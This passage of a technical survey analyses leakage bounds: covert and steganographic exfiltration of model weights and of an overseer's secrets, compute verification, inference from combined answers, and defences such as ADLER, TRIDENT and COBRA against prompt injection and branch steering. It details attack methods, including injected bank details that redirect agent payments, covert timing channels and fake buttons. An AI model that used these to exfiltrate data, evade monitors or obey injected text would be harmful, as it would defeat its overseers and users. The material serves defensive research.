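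The delay matters because the company may discover the attack before it finishes. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability p of detection each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 1%, a theft that takes 200 days succeeds 13% of the time, and one that takes 12.5 days succeeds 88% of the time.

These times also assume that the attacker can read every reply the service sends, but she receives only those sent to accounts she controls. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical user receives about ten pages of text a day, or 30 kilobytes. The attacker would need over 300,000 typical accounts to receive 1% of a terabyte in a day. The copying campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges in about three months. At the average of 2 kilobytes per message used by Rinberg and colleagues, a campaign of that size would receive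 about 300 gigabytes of text. Under the seed check, that text could hide 1.5 gigabytes, which is less than the 10 gigabytes needed for a one-terabyte model compressed 100-fold. A limit on the total text sent to each group of linked accounts can therefore add a great deal of protection, if the company can identify the groups.

Attackers can hide much more data in a service's output if it sends images, speech or video rather than just text. Each of these formats would need its own version of the check for text.

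### Partial copies and small secrets

Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is far less valuable to an attacker than all of it. This is probably true if half of the layers are missing. But their compression method works in rounds, each recording the errors left by the previous one. An attacker could send the first round for every layer and then the corrections. If the company caught her halfway through, she would already have a rough copy of the whole model. The security game does not count this as a win, because it requires every bit to be correct, but it still limits how many bits she can receive.

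Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the model from another system, and so may need to leak only the decryption key from the main server instead of the weights. At 0.5% of 17 bits per token, a 128-bit key fits into about 1,500 tokens, the length of one long reply. The seed check barely delays this attack, which is consistent with Moskowitz and Kang's argument about short messages. The operator therefore has to keep the key away from any computer that writes replies.

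The same problem affects an overseer's secrets. A hidden override phrase is much smaller than a model, and about 24,000 tokens can carry the 2,000 bits that describe the 100-feature linear filter. Either secret can leak within a day under a limit that protects a terabyte of weights for months.

Very slow leaks are less of a threat to the weights. Rinberg and colleagues argue that a model stolen over several years may no longer be worth much by the time the thief has all of it. But a key or a customer's medical record may stay valuable for longer. An operator also has to count the total leaked over the whole life of the secret, because 5 gigabytes a day adds up to 1.8 terabytes in a year.

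### Several channels at once

The 0.5% limit applies only to the choice of tokens. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the server has no timing channel or other side channel, which is hard to ensure for a service that displays its replies token by token. If the server could send each token slightly early or late, and the receiver could tell the difference, the timing would carry one bit per token. At 250 billion tokens a day, this comes to 31 gigabytes a day, six times as much as the seed check lets through. The researchers recommend sending replies at a steady pace and padding them to standard lengths, much as Lampson's operating system would fix a program's running time.

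The server must not be able to choose the seeds. If it can try thousands of seeds for the same prompt, it can send ten bits by generating replies until one encodes them. An honest server would have produced the same reply with that seed, so the reply passes every check. A trusted device therefore has to generate the seeds and limit the number of attempts. The attacker also must not have access to the verification server, the records or the random selection of samples.

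Covert channels that are acceptable individually can add up. Ten thousand servers with one timing channel each, at the Orange Book's acceptable rate of one bit per second, could together send 108 megabytes a day. At that rate, they could leak a 10-gigabyte compressed model in about three months. Attackers can also split a message between two channels so that each carries only random-looking bits, as with the two harmless answers that together disclosed a four-bit secret. Limiting the total capacity of all the channels also limits this kind of leak, but only if the operator knows about every channel.

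If a theft is fast, a sampled check may detect it only after the data have left. Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and has each of them send a small share of the weights at once, before anyone can respond. The upload limit protects against this attack because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the theft first. Brown and colleagues also favour a watermark hidden in the weights, which is cheap and fairly hard to remove. It can help a company prove where a stolen model came from but doesn't prevent the theft.

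### Checking agreements on AI computing

Governments that agree to limit AI development would want to check what happens inside each other's data centres. Here the suspected leaker is the data centre's owner, usually called the prover, who might run forbidden work alongside the declared work and smuggle out the results. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, proposes to make this difficult by limiting the information in the data centre's output that the declared work can't explain.

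The prover isolates its computers so that all their traffic passes through a device belonging to the verifier. The device sees only encrypted data and records a cryptographic commitment to it, which keeps the data secret but prevents the prover from changing it later. From time to time, the verifier picks a random output, and the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts this output well.

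The more accurately the permitted computation predicts the output tokens, the less information can be hidden in them. If it gives each token that actually appears a probability of 99%, the unexplained information is log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits per token. A data centre that sends out 250 billion tokens a day could then hide about 450 megabytes in each day's output.

Neither side has to trust the other's hardware. The paper describes three ways to repeat a computation without disclosing the prover's secrets:

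- The prover repeats it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls.
- The verifier repeats it inside an enclosure that the prover controls.
- The prover supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a result is correct without revealing the data behind it.

Zero-knowledge proofs require by far the most computation of the options. Rinberg and colleagues report that, for models the size of LLaMA-2, producing one takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. The proposal includes a plan for a prototype.

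*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Optical splitters copy the traffic on every cable, and the system stores a short fingerprint of it for later checks. A gateway removes variations in timing and in the technical headers of messages, which a later check of the content would miss. Both sides contribute to the random numbers the gateway needs, so neither can control them. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with materials a relatively small part of the total. This estimate doesn't include repeating computations for a large data centre. For that task, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that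 each side bring computers it trusts and that the two sides compare the results.

A limit on unexplained output works best against the secret training of a large model for use elsewhere, because the weights are hard to smuggle out. It is much weaker against secret research, because the results can be very small. A test of a new training method can end in a yes or no, and identifying the best of a thousand settings takes ten bits. The prover could hide many such results in a single day's output.

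The prover could also run forbidden work in an undeclared building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an earlier version of the paper by Cankaya and colleagues, leaves this problem outside its scope. At a declared site, the prover can exaggerate how much computing the permitted work needs and use the surplus for something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers a prover who submits code with unnecessary calculations but doesn't run them. It rates this as harder to detect than false claims about how often a program ran.

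Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that measuring a data centre's electricity use as an additional check reveals little on its own. They calculated how much hidden computing a record of power use cannot rule out, as a share of the declared capacity. For Nvidia's A100 chips, the worst case was 116%, so the record couldn't exclude a hidden workload larger than the declared one. A schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work could hide at least 41%. Under the strictest rules they considered, which included letting the verifier repeat the declared work under the same operating conditions, the figure fell to 5.9%.

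## Limits on what a language model's permitted answers reveal

Even with no message hidden in its wording, a model can reveal a secret through answers that are harmless separately. Suppose a company's chatbot must not disclose a product's launch date, but may say that the launch is three weeks after the annual trade fair begins and that the fair begins on 4 May. Anyone who gets both answers can work out that the launch is on 25 May. A filter that checks each answer separately would allow both.

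Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that answers a filter accepted individually could together increase an adversary's knowledge of prohibited subjects. They conclude that a provider should measure what an adversary can infer from all the answers combined. The secret here is the answer to a prohibited question, so an adversary can succeed without finding a gap in the filter.

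### Measuring a gain in prohibited knowledge

The measure compares the adversary's belief in the right answer to a prohibited question before and after she has read the model's replies. If her belief rises from p to q, the leakage is

q × log₂(q/p).

The logarithm alone is the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for a rise from 10% to 90%, since both are ninefold. Multiplying it by the final belief gives 0.03 bits for the first rise and 2.9 bits for the second.

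This weighting also means that small leaks can combine into a large one. Suppose an adversary gives a certain answer a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and each reply is independent evidence that multiplies the odds by 1,000. After two replies, the adversary would give that answer about a 50% chance.

| Replies | Belief in the right answer | Leakage so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 bits |
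| 2 | 50% | 9.5 bits |
| 3 | 99.9% | 19.9 bits |

A provider who measured only the first reply would find almost no leakage.

Glukhov and colleagues base their guarantee on the expected leakage, which averages over the replies the model might give and adds up the leakage for every conclusion the provider prohibits. Mutual information is similar but counts all conclusions. If an adversary becomes certain of something the provider doesn't mind her believing, the mutual information may be high while the prohibited leakage is zero.

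Information censorship limits this expected leakage. A mechanism between the model and its users provides information censorship for k answers if, for every adversary in a chosen collection, no set of k queries has an expected leakage above ε. (This ε is an amount of information, unlike the ε of differential privacy.) The collection describes what adversaries may already believe, and the limit depends heavily on it. For example, the date of the trade fair reveals the launch date to someone who knows about the three weeks, but very little to someone who doesn't. A provider therefore has to include well-informed adversaries in the collection, but may not know how much they know.

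### Adding up separate answers

Nobody can check every possible set of k queries to a chatbot. Glukhov and colleagues therefore prove a composition theorem, which starts from a limit on single answers. If the expected leakage of any one answer is at most ε, then k answers together leak at most

kε + Σ I(answer j; answers 1 to j − 1 | secret),

where the sum runs from j = 2 to k. The extra term measures how much each answer reveals about the earlier ones to someone who already knows the secret. It is zero if the answers are independent for such a person, for example if each one reports the secret with its own random error.

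The extra term is large in the trade fair example because someone who knows the launch date and hears when the fair begins can calculate the gap between them, so one answer predicts the other. The term also accounts for the whole leak in the earlier example of a random key and an encoded secret, where ε is zero. A provider can't easily rule out such dependence in a general-purpose model, because many of its answers rely on the same facts.

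The theorem also covers only non-adaptive queries, which the adversary chooses in advance. It assumes that the mechanism ignores earlier answers, since she can ask each question in a separate conversation. Adaptive queries can break the bound. Suppose a model stores a confidential yes/no fact under a random reference number between one and a million. It gives anyone the number, which reveals nothing about the fact. When asked about a particular number, it gives the true answer if the number is right and "no" otherwise.

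An adversary who has to write both queries in advance can ask for the number in the first and guess it in the second. The guess is right one time in a million, so the pair leaks a millionth of a bit. If she can wait for the first answer, she can use the number in her second query and learn the whole fact. The theorem's formula would still give a limit of about a millionth of a bit for this adaptive pair, because each answer leaks almost nothing to someone with her initial beliefs and the extra term is zero. That term is zero because anyone who knows the fact can predict the second answer. Differential privacy avoids this failure because its guarantee for each answer holds whatever the earlier answers were.

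Even for queries fixed in advance, a small expected leakage can be misleading, because the proof averages over the adversary's initial beliefs. Suppose the provider prohibits a single conclusion that the adversary considers a one-in-a-million possibility, and the answers always reveal whether it is true. If it is true, she gains 20 bits, but she thinks this is so unlikely that the expected leakage is only 0.00002 bits. This averaging is why the theorem can add up leaks even though the leaks in the table grow much faster than the number of replies. For a random six-digit code, the provider can avoid the problem by prohibiting all million possible values, so that full disclosure counts as 20 bits.

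### Answering one query in a hundred

The October 2024 version of the paper describes a simple mechanism that satisfies the limit. It uses randomized response. With probability t, the user receives the model's real answer, and otherwise an empty reply. The empty reply reveals nothing, because the decision to withhold an answer doesn't depend on what the answer says. To keep the expected leakage of one reply at or below ε, the provider sets

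t = ε / (largest expected leakage of one real answer),

or t = 1 if the ratio is greater than 1.

Suppose one real answer can leak one unit of information, and the provider wants 100 answers to leak at most one unit in total. If the answers are independent, each may leak 0.01 units, so t is 0.01 and the model answers about 1% of the time.

Even this severe restriction protects the secret only on average, because the mechanism doesn't reduce how much each real answer reveals. If one real answer discloses the secret completely, an adversary who sends 100 suitable queries has a 63% chance of learning it. To reduce this chance to 1%, the provider would have to answer only about one query in 10,000.

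If an empty reply is worthless to honest users, the mechanism reduces the model's expected usefulness to a fraction t of what it was, or 1% in the example. The provider could apply the mechanism only to sensitive subjects, but would then have to recognise every question that could contribute to a prohibited conclusion.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a bound for every mechanism that provides information censorship. It treats usefulness as the information an honest user gains from an answer. This gain is at most

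ε + H(what the user wants to know | what the adversary wants to know) + (information about permitted conclusions),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the user's question once the adversary's question has an answer. The last term is the information the same answer gives the adversary about conclusions that the provider permits. The bound applies for every prohibited question and every adversary in the collection, so the smallest value counts.

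In the trade fair example, suppose every possible launch date is prohibited knowledge, so the last term is zero. If everyone knows that the launch comes three weeks after the fair, the launch date determines the date of the fair. H is then zero, and the chatbot can tell an ordinary visitor at most ε bits about when the fair begins. If the gap is equally likely to be any of eight lengths, H is three bits and the limit rises to ε + 3 bits. The bound is strict for questions whose answers serve both honest and dishonest purposes, but has little effect on questions unrelated to the secret.

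### A claimed minimum number of queries

Instead of limiting the leakage from a given number of queries, a provider may want to know how many queries an attacker needs. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a formula for this. If each answer leaks at most I bits about the secret, they claim that an attacker who accepts an error probability of r needs at least

log₂(1/r) / I

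queries, even with adaptive querying. They suggest that providers use the formula to translate limits on disclosure and on the number of queries into safety margins. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?*, an article from the university where both work, likewise presents it as a way to predict the minimum number of queries an adversary needs.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the formula on seven language models with three kinds of attack. The attackers tried to obtain a model's hidden instructions, to make it produce prohibited output, or to recover text it was supposed to have forgotten. For each case, Kaneko and Baldwin estimated the leakage I and counted the queries before the attack succeeded. They plotted the two on logarithmic scales and fitted a line. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries.

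With adaptive querying, the slopes for the seven models were between −1.03 and −0.97. With queries that didn't use earlier answers, they were between −0.32 and 0.26, so extra leakage did little to help. The paper describes all the adaptive slopes as statistically indistinguishable from −1, although one test of DeepSeek-R1 had a p-value of 0.039, which is unsurprising among more than a dozen tests.

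In the experiments, attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about a hundred when she also saw its token probabilities, and a few dozen when she saw the model's full reasoning. This is good evidence that providers can slow attackers down by returning less information.

But a slope of −1 shows only that the number of queries was proportional to 1/I. That would also be true if the formula used 1 or 50 in place of log₂(1/r), so the slope doesn't confirm the formula. The theorem is also false as stated. Suppose the secret is the result of a fair coin toss and the model always reports it correctly. Each answer then carries one bit, and one query reveals the result with certainty. According to the theorem, however, an attacker who accepts a 1% chance of error needs at least log₂(100), or 6.6, queries, which would mean collecting 6.6 bits of information about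 a one-bit secret.

The mistake is in the last steps of the proof. The total leakage must indeed be at least the initial uncertainty minus an allowance for errors. Kaneko and Baldwin show that this allowance is less than log₂(1/r) and conclude that the total leakage must be at least log₂(1/r). This does not follow, because an upper limit on the amount subtracted doesn't show that the remainder is at least that large. The final version in the NeurIPS proceedings contains the same theorem and proof.

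### The correct bound

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a valid minimum. For a secret with K equally likely values, an attacker who is wrong with probability at most r needs at least

(log₂K − h(r) − r log₂(K − 1)) / C

queries, where C is the most information one answer can carry and h(r) = r log₂(1/r) + (1 − r) log₂(1/(1 − r)). The numerator is the initial uncertainty minus the allowance for errors. For long secrets, Kaneko and Baldwin themselves give a slightly weaker form, with (1 − r) log₂K − 1 in the numerator.

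The table compares the two formulas for an error probability of 1%, rounded up to whole queries.

| Secret and answers | Bits per answer | Kaneko and Baldwin's minimum | Fano's minimum | Queries that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss, always correct | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss, each answer correct 90% of the time | 0.53 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| Random 100-bit string, one exact bit per answer | 1 | 7 | 99 | 100 |

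In the second row, the attacker takes the majority of five answers with independent errors, and that majority is wrong only 0.9% of the time. The claimed minimum of 13 is therefore wrong for noisy answers too. It comes closer when the answers are very noisy. If each is correct 51% of the time, about 13,500 are enough, while the claimed minimum is about 23,000. For the 100-bit string, the claimed minimum is true but far too low to be useful.

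A second theorem in the paper shows that an attacker who keeps asking about a yes/no secret until the evidence is strong enough needs, on average, at most about log₂(1/r)/I queries. For such secrets, the formula is a better guide to how many queries are enough than to how many are necessary.

### Why the leakage per answer is hard to know

Kaneko and Baldwin define I as the leakage of the most revealing query, but they calculate it from the attacker's initial beliefs. If the attacker adapts her queries to earlier answers, later answers can leak far more. Suppose a model protects a random 1,000-bit document with a random 20-bit password. The attacker can ask for one bit of the password at a time, or submit a complete password and receive the document if it is right. At the start, no query leaks more than one bit on average, because a guess at the whole password almost always fails. After 20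 one-bit queries, the attacker knows the password, and her next query can leak all 1,000 bits of the document.

The secret (the password and the document) contains 1,020 bits. Fano's inequality with one bit per answer would give a minimum of about 1,010 queries, but the attacker needs only 21. C must therefore be a capacity, which covers every query and any beliefs the attacker might come to hold. This model's capacity is about 1,000 bits, so the minimum is two queries, which is true but weak.

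The way researchers measure leakage can also make their estimate too low. Kaneko and Baldwin trained neural networks to find statistical connections between a model's replies and the success of an attack. Each of their three methods gives a lower bound on I, because a network may miss some connections. They took the highest of the three and called the result conservative, but it is not conservative for a defender. I is in the denominator of the formula for the required number of queries, so underestimating I makes that number look too high.

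Suppose a provider estimates that each answer leaks 0.1 bits about a 100-bit secret, and caps each user at 500 queries. Fano's inequality implies that an attacker who accepts a 1% chance of error needs at least 989 queries, so the cap appears safe. If each answer can actually leak 0.5 bits, the minimum falls to 198 queries, and the cap may let an attacker recover the whole secret.

A defender needs an upper limit on C and can get one by counting the possible answers. This works well for a yes/no filter. But a single free-text reply could carry thousands of bits, far more than most short secrets contain, so the count provides no useful guarantee after even one reply.

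Fano's inequality is also better for ruling out near-certain success by an attacker than for proving that her success is very unlikely. If the answers leak an average of 50 bits about a 100-bit secret, the weaker form of the inequality limits her chance of guessing the secret to 51%. If she receives only 50 yes/no answers, the counting bound limits her chance to 2^−50.

Neither formula fits every attack, because an attacker may not need to identify a secret. Someone who wants prohibited output needs to find one message that works, and may find it by luck. The counting bound suits this case better because it includes the chance that a blind guess succeeds.

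### A ledger for answers about private documents

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, ADLER, that calculates a leakage value for every token before writing it, so leakage doesn't have to be estimated afterwards. ADLER combines a small model on the user's device with a large model in the cloud. The small model reads a private document that must be kept secret from the cloud provider. The cloud model receives only what the user has approved, such as the question.

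In some systems of this type, the two models exchange messages that reveal more than the final answer. In one common design, the small model sends drafts for the large model to correct, which speeds up writing. Yuan and colleagues tested this design with a random six-digit code in the document. Its answers never included the code, but in 5 of 48 sessions in which the user asked for the code, the device sent all six digits to the cloud in drafts that the large model rejected.

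ADLER sends the cloud only the public information and the answer as it stands so far. The content of its messages therefore reveals nothing about the document that the answer doesn't. (Their timing might, and the guarantee doesn't cover that.) A ledger on the user's device then limits how much the answer itself reveals:

1. The cloud model supplies the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The device turns them into a public reference, which gives every token some probability and doesn't depend on the document.
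2. The device raises the probabilities of tokens that the document supports and lowers the others.
3. It calculates the charge Σ μ(x) ln(μ(x)/p(x)), where p(x) is a token's probability in the public reference and μ(x) its new probability. If the charge exceeds the remaining budget, the device makes a smaller change.
4. It deducts the charge and draws a token at random from the new probabilities. Once the budget has run out, the rest of the answer comes from the public reference.

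Charges are measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Suppose the public reference gives "Yes" a probability of 20% and "No" 80%, and the document leads the device to raise "Yes" to 90%. The charge is 0.9 × ln(4.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.125), or 1.15 nats. It is the same whichever word the device then draws, and it is zero if the device leaves the probabilities unchanged.

When the reference assigns equal probability to all ten digits, writing one digit of the code with certainty uses ln(10), or 2.3 nats, of the device's budget. All six digits use 13.8 nats, so a budget of 16 is enough for the whole code, while a budget of 4 is not enough for even two digits. Yuan and colleagues prove that with a budget of 4, the cloud provider's chance of guessing the code is at most 0.34. They have no guarantee for a budget of 16, although the code never appeared in an answer at either budget in their tests. Without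 a budget, the code appeared in 46 of the 48 answers to users who asked for it.

The ledger handles adaptive querying better than the theorem of Glukhov and colleagues, because each charge accounts for everything the device has written so far. The guarantee holds even if the cloud model returns misleading probabilities to extract information. Budgets add up across answers, so four answers about the same document, each with a budget of 4, have a total budget of 16, and the guarantee for the code no longer holds. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping one ledger per document.

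A strict budget can remove most of the benefit of using the document. In one test, the system solved school mathematics problems whose numbers were visible only to the small model. Without a budget, each answer used an average of 72 nats, and accuracy was 83%, compared with 41% for the small model alone. With a budget of 16 nats, accuracy was 2%, about the same as for the cloud model without the numbers. Short answers to questions about documents used fewer nats, and in some of those tests a budget of 16 preserved most of the gain. When the cloud model instead wrote a program for the mathematics problems without seeing the numbers, and the device ran it on them, 69% of the answers were correct and nothing was revealed.

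The 0.34 guarantee holds for every document and every strategy of the cloud provider, but it limits only the average leakage over the device's random choice of tokens. Suppose the whole code were a single token with a probability of one in a million in the public reference. The device could raise that probability to about 34%, and the ledger would show a charge of only 4 nats. If the device then drew that token, it would disclose the entire code.

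Yuan and colleagues note that the ledger can use stricter charges based on a family of measures called Rényi divergences. These charges limit unusually large leaks but make the answers less useful. The table shows the highest possible chance of guessing a random six-digit code under three kinds of limit. The Rényi figures follow from a standard inequality. Under the worst-case limit, no transcript can be more than e^budget times as likely as it is under the public reference.

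| Budget in nats | Average limit (used in the tests) | Rényi divergence of order 2 | Worst-case limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 0.74% | 0.0055% |
| 8 | 63% | 5.5% | 0.30% |
| 16 | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

With the average limit, a user who wants to keep the provider's chance at or below 0.1% must set a budget of no more than 0.006 nats, so the device can hardly use the document.

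## An agent that counts the bits it learns from untrusted text

ADLER's ledger limits how much an answer reveals about a private document. A similar ledger can limit how much an outsider's text influences an AI agent. Agents read emails and web pages that anyone may have written, and hiding instructions for the agent in such text is called indirect prompt injection. *Trident* (2026) describes a defence, TRIDENT, that measures this influence in bits and gives the agent a budget for it.

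Suppose a user's manager, Jane, forwards an email from a caterer with an invoice and a few requests, and the user tells an agent to deal with them. An attacker has added a line with new bank details, and an ordinary agent that reads it may pay the wrong account. Some defences, such as CaMeL, make the agent write its whole plan before it reads anything untrusted. This blocks the attack, but the agent can't complete the task because it needs the email to find out what to do.

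### Three models and a monitor

TRIDENT divides the work among three language models:

- The planner decides what to do next but never sees untrusted text.
- The reader sees the untrusted text and answers the planner's questions about it. It has no tools or permissions, and it starts each question with an empty memory.
- The policy writer sets rules for the task, using only the user's request, the administrator's general rules and the descriptions of the tools. It finishes before the reader sees the email.

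An ordinary program, the monitor, checks everything these models produce. The guarantees hold even if a model makes mistakes or obeys the attacker.

The planner specifies what form the answer to each question may take. If there is a fixed, finite list of possible answers, such as yes and no, the monitor can show the answer to the planner. If the answer is free text, such as a drafted reply, the monitor stores it and gives the planner only a label, such as h2. The planner can then put h2 into an email without seeing the text it stands for.

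In the caterer example, the administrator's rules permit payments of up to $5,000 to three vendors on file and require the account number to come from the company's vendor records. The bank details in the email therefore can't divert the payment to the attacker. But the rules accept an amount taken from the email, so the attacker could inflate the bill up to the $5,000 cap. If the planner proposes an action that the administrator permits but the rules for this task don't, the monitor usually asks the user to approve it.

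### Charging for answers and failures

The administrator gives each task two budgets, an influence budget β for answers and a feedback budget σ for reports of success or failure. An answer with n possible values uses log₂ n bits of β. For the caterer's email, the planner has the reader fill in a form with four fields and then proposes a payment.

| Item | What the planner sees | Charge |
|---|---|---|
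| Whether the email contains an invoice | yes or no | 1 bit of β |
| Which vendor on file sent it | one of three names | log₂3, or 1.58 bits of β |
| The amount | a label | none |
| A drafted reply | a label | none |
| Whether the reader completed the form | success or failure | 1 bit of σ |
| Whether the payment went through | success or failure | 1 bit of σ |

FIDES, an earlier system introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), measured single answers this way. The paper proposes that a policy could let a yes/no answer affect important actions because the answer carries only one bit of influence. But FIDES keeps no running total, so 30 such answers could carry 30 bits without breaking any rule.

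TRIDENT counts the same number of bits for a question whatever the answer is. If it counted one bit for "yes" and none for "no", an attacker who controlled the answers could give any number of "no" answers before a single "yes" without exceeding a one-bit budget. Over 1,000 questions, she could choose among 1,001 different sequences, although one bit should allow only two.

The monitor also checks whether the planner has enough budget left for an answer, and it does this without looking at the answer. If the planner doesn't, it receives a fixed notice. Like the simulatable refusals of a confidential database, the notice reveals nothing about the hidden text.

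A failure counts as one bit because an attacker can cause it. Her email might make the reader give an invalid answer, or put a forbidden value into a sealed field so that the monitor blocks the payment. If failures weren't counted, she could send the planner one bit per attempt without using any of the budget. The monitor therefore reserves the bit before it runs any check that might depend on hidden text, and counts it even if the action succeeds. Fetching Jane's email uses none of the budget, because the rules allow it whatever the email contains and the planner receives only a label.

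### Counting the possible runs

The theorem in *Trident* states that an attacker can select among at most 2^(β+σ) observable traces. An observable trace is the record of the planner's proposals, the monitor's replies and the actions carried out. It includes the labels of sealed texts but not their contents.

The proof counts sequences of replies, much as the counting bound counts transcripts. In the caterer example, the reader fails to complete the form in one possible run. If the reader reports that there is no invoice, it can still name any of the three vendors, which makes three more runs. If it reports an invoice, the payment to each vendor can succeed or fail, which makes another six. These ten runs are within the limit of 2^5, or 32, for budgets of β = 3 and σ = 2. The limit holds even though the planner chooses each question based on earlier answers, because the count covers every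 branch. If both budgets are zero, the attacker can't change the trace.

The theorem compares runs with the same user request, rules, user decisions and random choices by the models. It also assumes that:

- every action passes through the monitor
- the planner can't observe timing
- each tool's description correctly lists the data that the tool reads and changes
- every action that the monitor allows finishes successfully

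Mistakes in the setup can break the guarantee. If an administrator marks a calendar as trusted but outsiders can add events to it, their text reaches the planner directly and the agent doesn't count its bits.

The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The proof covers a formal model of the monitor, and the researchers verified only selected parts of the monitor's actual code.

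As with the counting bound, this limits the risk. If randomly drawn replies would lead to a harmful trace with probability p, an attacker who picks the replies succeeds with probability at most 2^(β+σ) × p. This limit is useful only if harmful traces are rare and the budgets are small.

### Tests with and without a cap

The researchers tested TRIDENT on ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks they created. In 43 of them, untrusted text determines part of the plan, and the attack is inside text that the agent has to read. The researchers avoided the newest models because these resist standard attacks so well that a defence would have little left to prevent.

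| Model | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, TRIDENT | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, TRIDENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 54.2% | 68.1% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.9% | 64.4% | 12.9% | 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23.3% | 55.2% | 62.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.1% | 74.2% | 26.0% | 3.9% |

The figures for TRIDENT are based on a careless user who approves every request, and there was about one request per run. With a careful user, who rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, no attack succeeded. The strongest attack designed against TRIDENT succeeded 10% of the time with the careless user and never with the careful one.

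CaMeL also stopped every attack but completed fewer than 10% of the tasks under attack. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a version of FIDES that asks for approvals completed more tasks than TRIDENT (75.2%). But in 90% of those runs, its planner read free text derived from untrusted data, and after that only the user's review could stop an attack.

Sealing the text caused few of TRIDENT's failures. Of the 48 failed runs the researchers examined, only one failed because the planner needed sealed text. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, and in 18 the reader answered incorrectly or the planner stopped too early.

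In all these runs, the researchers set the budgets too high to run out. *Trident* acknowledges that the measured safety therefore came from sealing the text, from the rules and from the user's review. The monitor still recorded how many bits each run used, and the median was 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model.

To estimate the effect of a cap, the researchers counted every recorded run that exceeded it as a failure. With GPT-4.1, a cap of 32 bits on each budget reduced task completion from 54.2% to 49.0% and successful attacks from 4.1% to 3.1%. With the other models, successful attacks fell to between 0.5% and 1.8%, but completion fell by 8 to 15 percentage points. The actual drop in completion might be smaller, because a planner that can see a small budget might make fewer queries.

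Budgets of this size permit a very large number of traces.

| Budgets | Total bits | Traces allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Caterer example | 5 | 32 |
| One recorded run, described below | 14.8 | about 29,000 |
| Median charges in the tests | 24 to 36 | 17 million to 69 billion |
| Cap of 32 bits on each budget | 64 | 18 billion billion |

Many of these traces may differ only in harmless ways. In the recorded run, the user asked the agent to compare two equipment offers and pay the cheapest supplier that could deliver on time. An attacker had added a different account number to one offer. The planner used two bits to ask whether each supplier could meet the deadline and 2.8 bits to find the right supplier among six past payments. Another six bits of influence came from the number of records in the reply to the payment, which has little to do with the attack. The remaining four bits were feedback.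 TRIDENT paid the right supplier in all three repetitions, while the undefended agent paid the attacker every time.

Adding up the bit counts for each output can also count the same influence twice. Clarkson and Schneider (2010), in *Quantification of Integrity*, give the example of a program that first outputs the last bit of an untrusted number and then its last two bits. The counts add up to three bits, but the outputs together contain only two bits of information about the number.

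### When one bit is enough

A single answer can still do serious harm if it selects a dangerous action that the rules permit. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. It studies agents that operate a computer through its screen and write their plans in advance, with an average of about 40 conditional branches per plan for what they may find there. A fake button may be enough to send the agent down a dangerous branch already in the plan, without the attacker giving it any instructions.

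Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, tested this on tasks from nine domains. The attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against the design that plans in advance, almost as often as against an ordinary agent (90.5%). Their system, COBRA, also fixes in advance which values and destinations each branch may use. It reduced the success rate to zero and kept 97% of the agent's usefulness on harmless tasks.

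This result fits the limit on risk. If a yes/no answer decides between a safe action and a harmful one, random replies cause harm half the time. One bit of influence then raises the limit on the probability of harm to 100%, so a smaller budget can't help unless it is zero. Restricting what each branch can do makes harmful traces rarer and may eliminate them.

TRIDENT did worst on three tasks in which the user simply told the agent to follow the instructions in a document. When every request was approved, attacks succeeded in 13.9% to 27.8% of these runs, because nothing distinguished the attacker's instructions from the ones the user wanted the agent to follow.

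### Influence and disclosure

Clarkson and Schneider describe disclosure as a flow of information from secret inputs to public outputs, and influence as its mirror image, a flow from untrusted inputs to trusted outputs. The same formula can measure both, but limiting one does not limit the other. Suppose a yes/no answer determines whether an agent emails a sealed report of 10,000 characters to an outsider. The attacker's influence is one bit, yet the email may disclose up to 80,000 bits. TRIDENT's budgets would not forbid the email, though its rules might. *Trident* leaves confidentiality to future work and gives a milder example, in which an agent accepts a meeting invitation and so reveals to the sender that the user is free at that time.

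Limiting the number of actions doesn't solve this problem either. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked example of an agent that has read a user's calendar and a password reset code, and may send one message per run. An injected instruction makes it send the code to the attacker. The monitor then blocks the message the user wanted, because the agent has reached its limit. If the agent sends the calendar before it reads the attacker's email, the same limit protects the code, because the agent can't send a second message.

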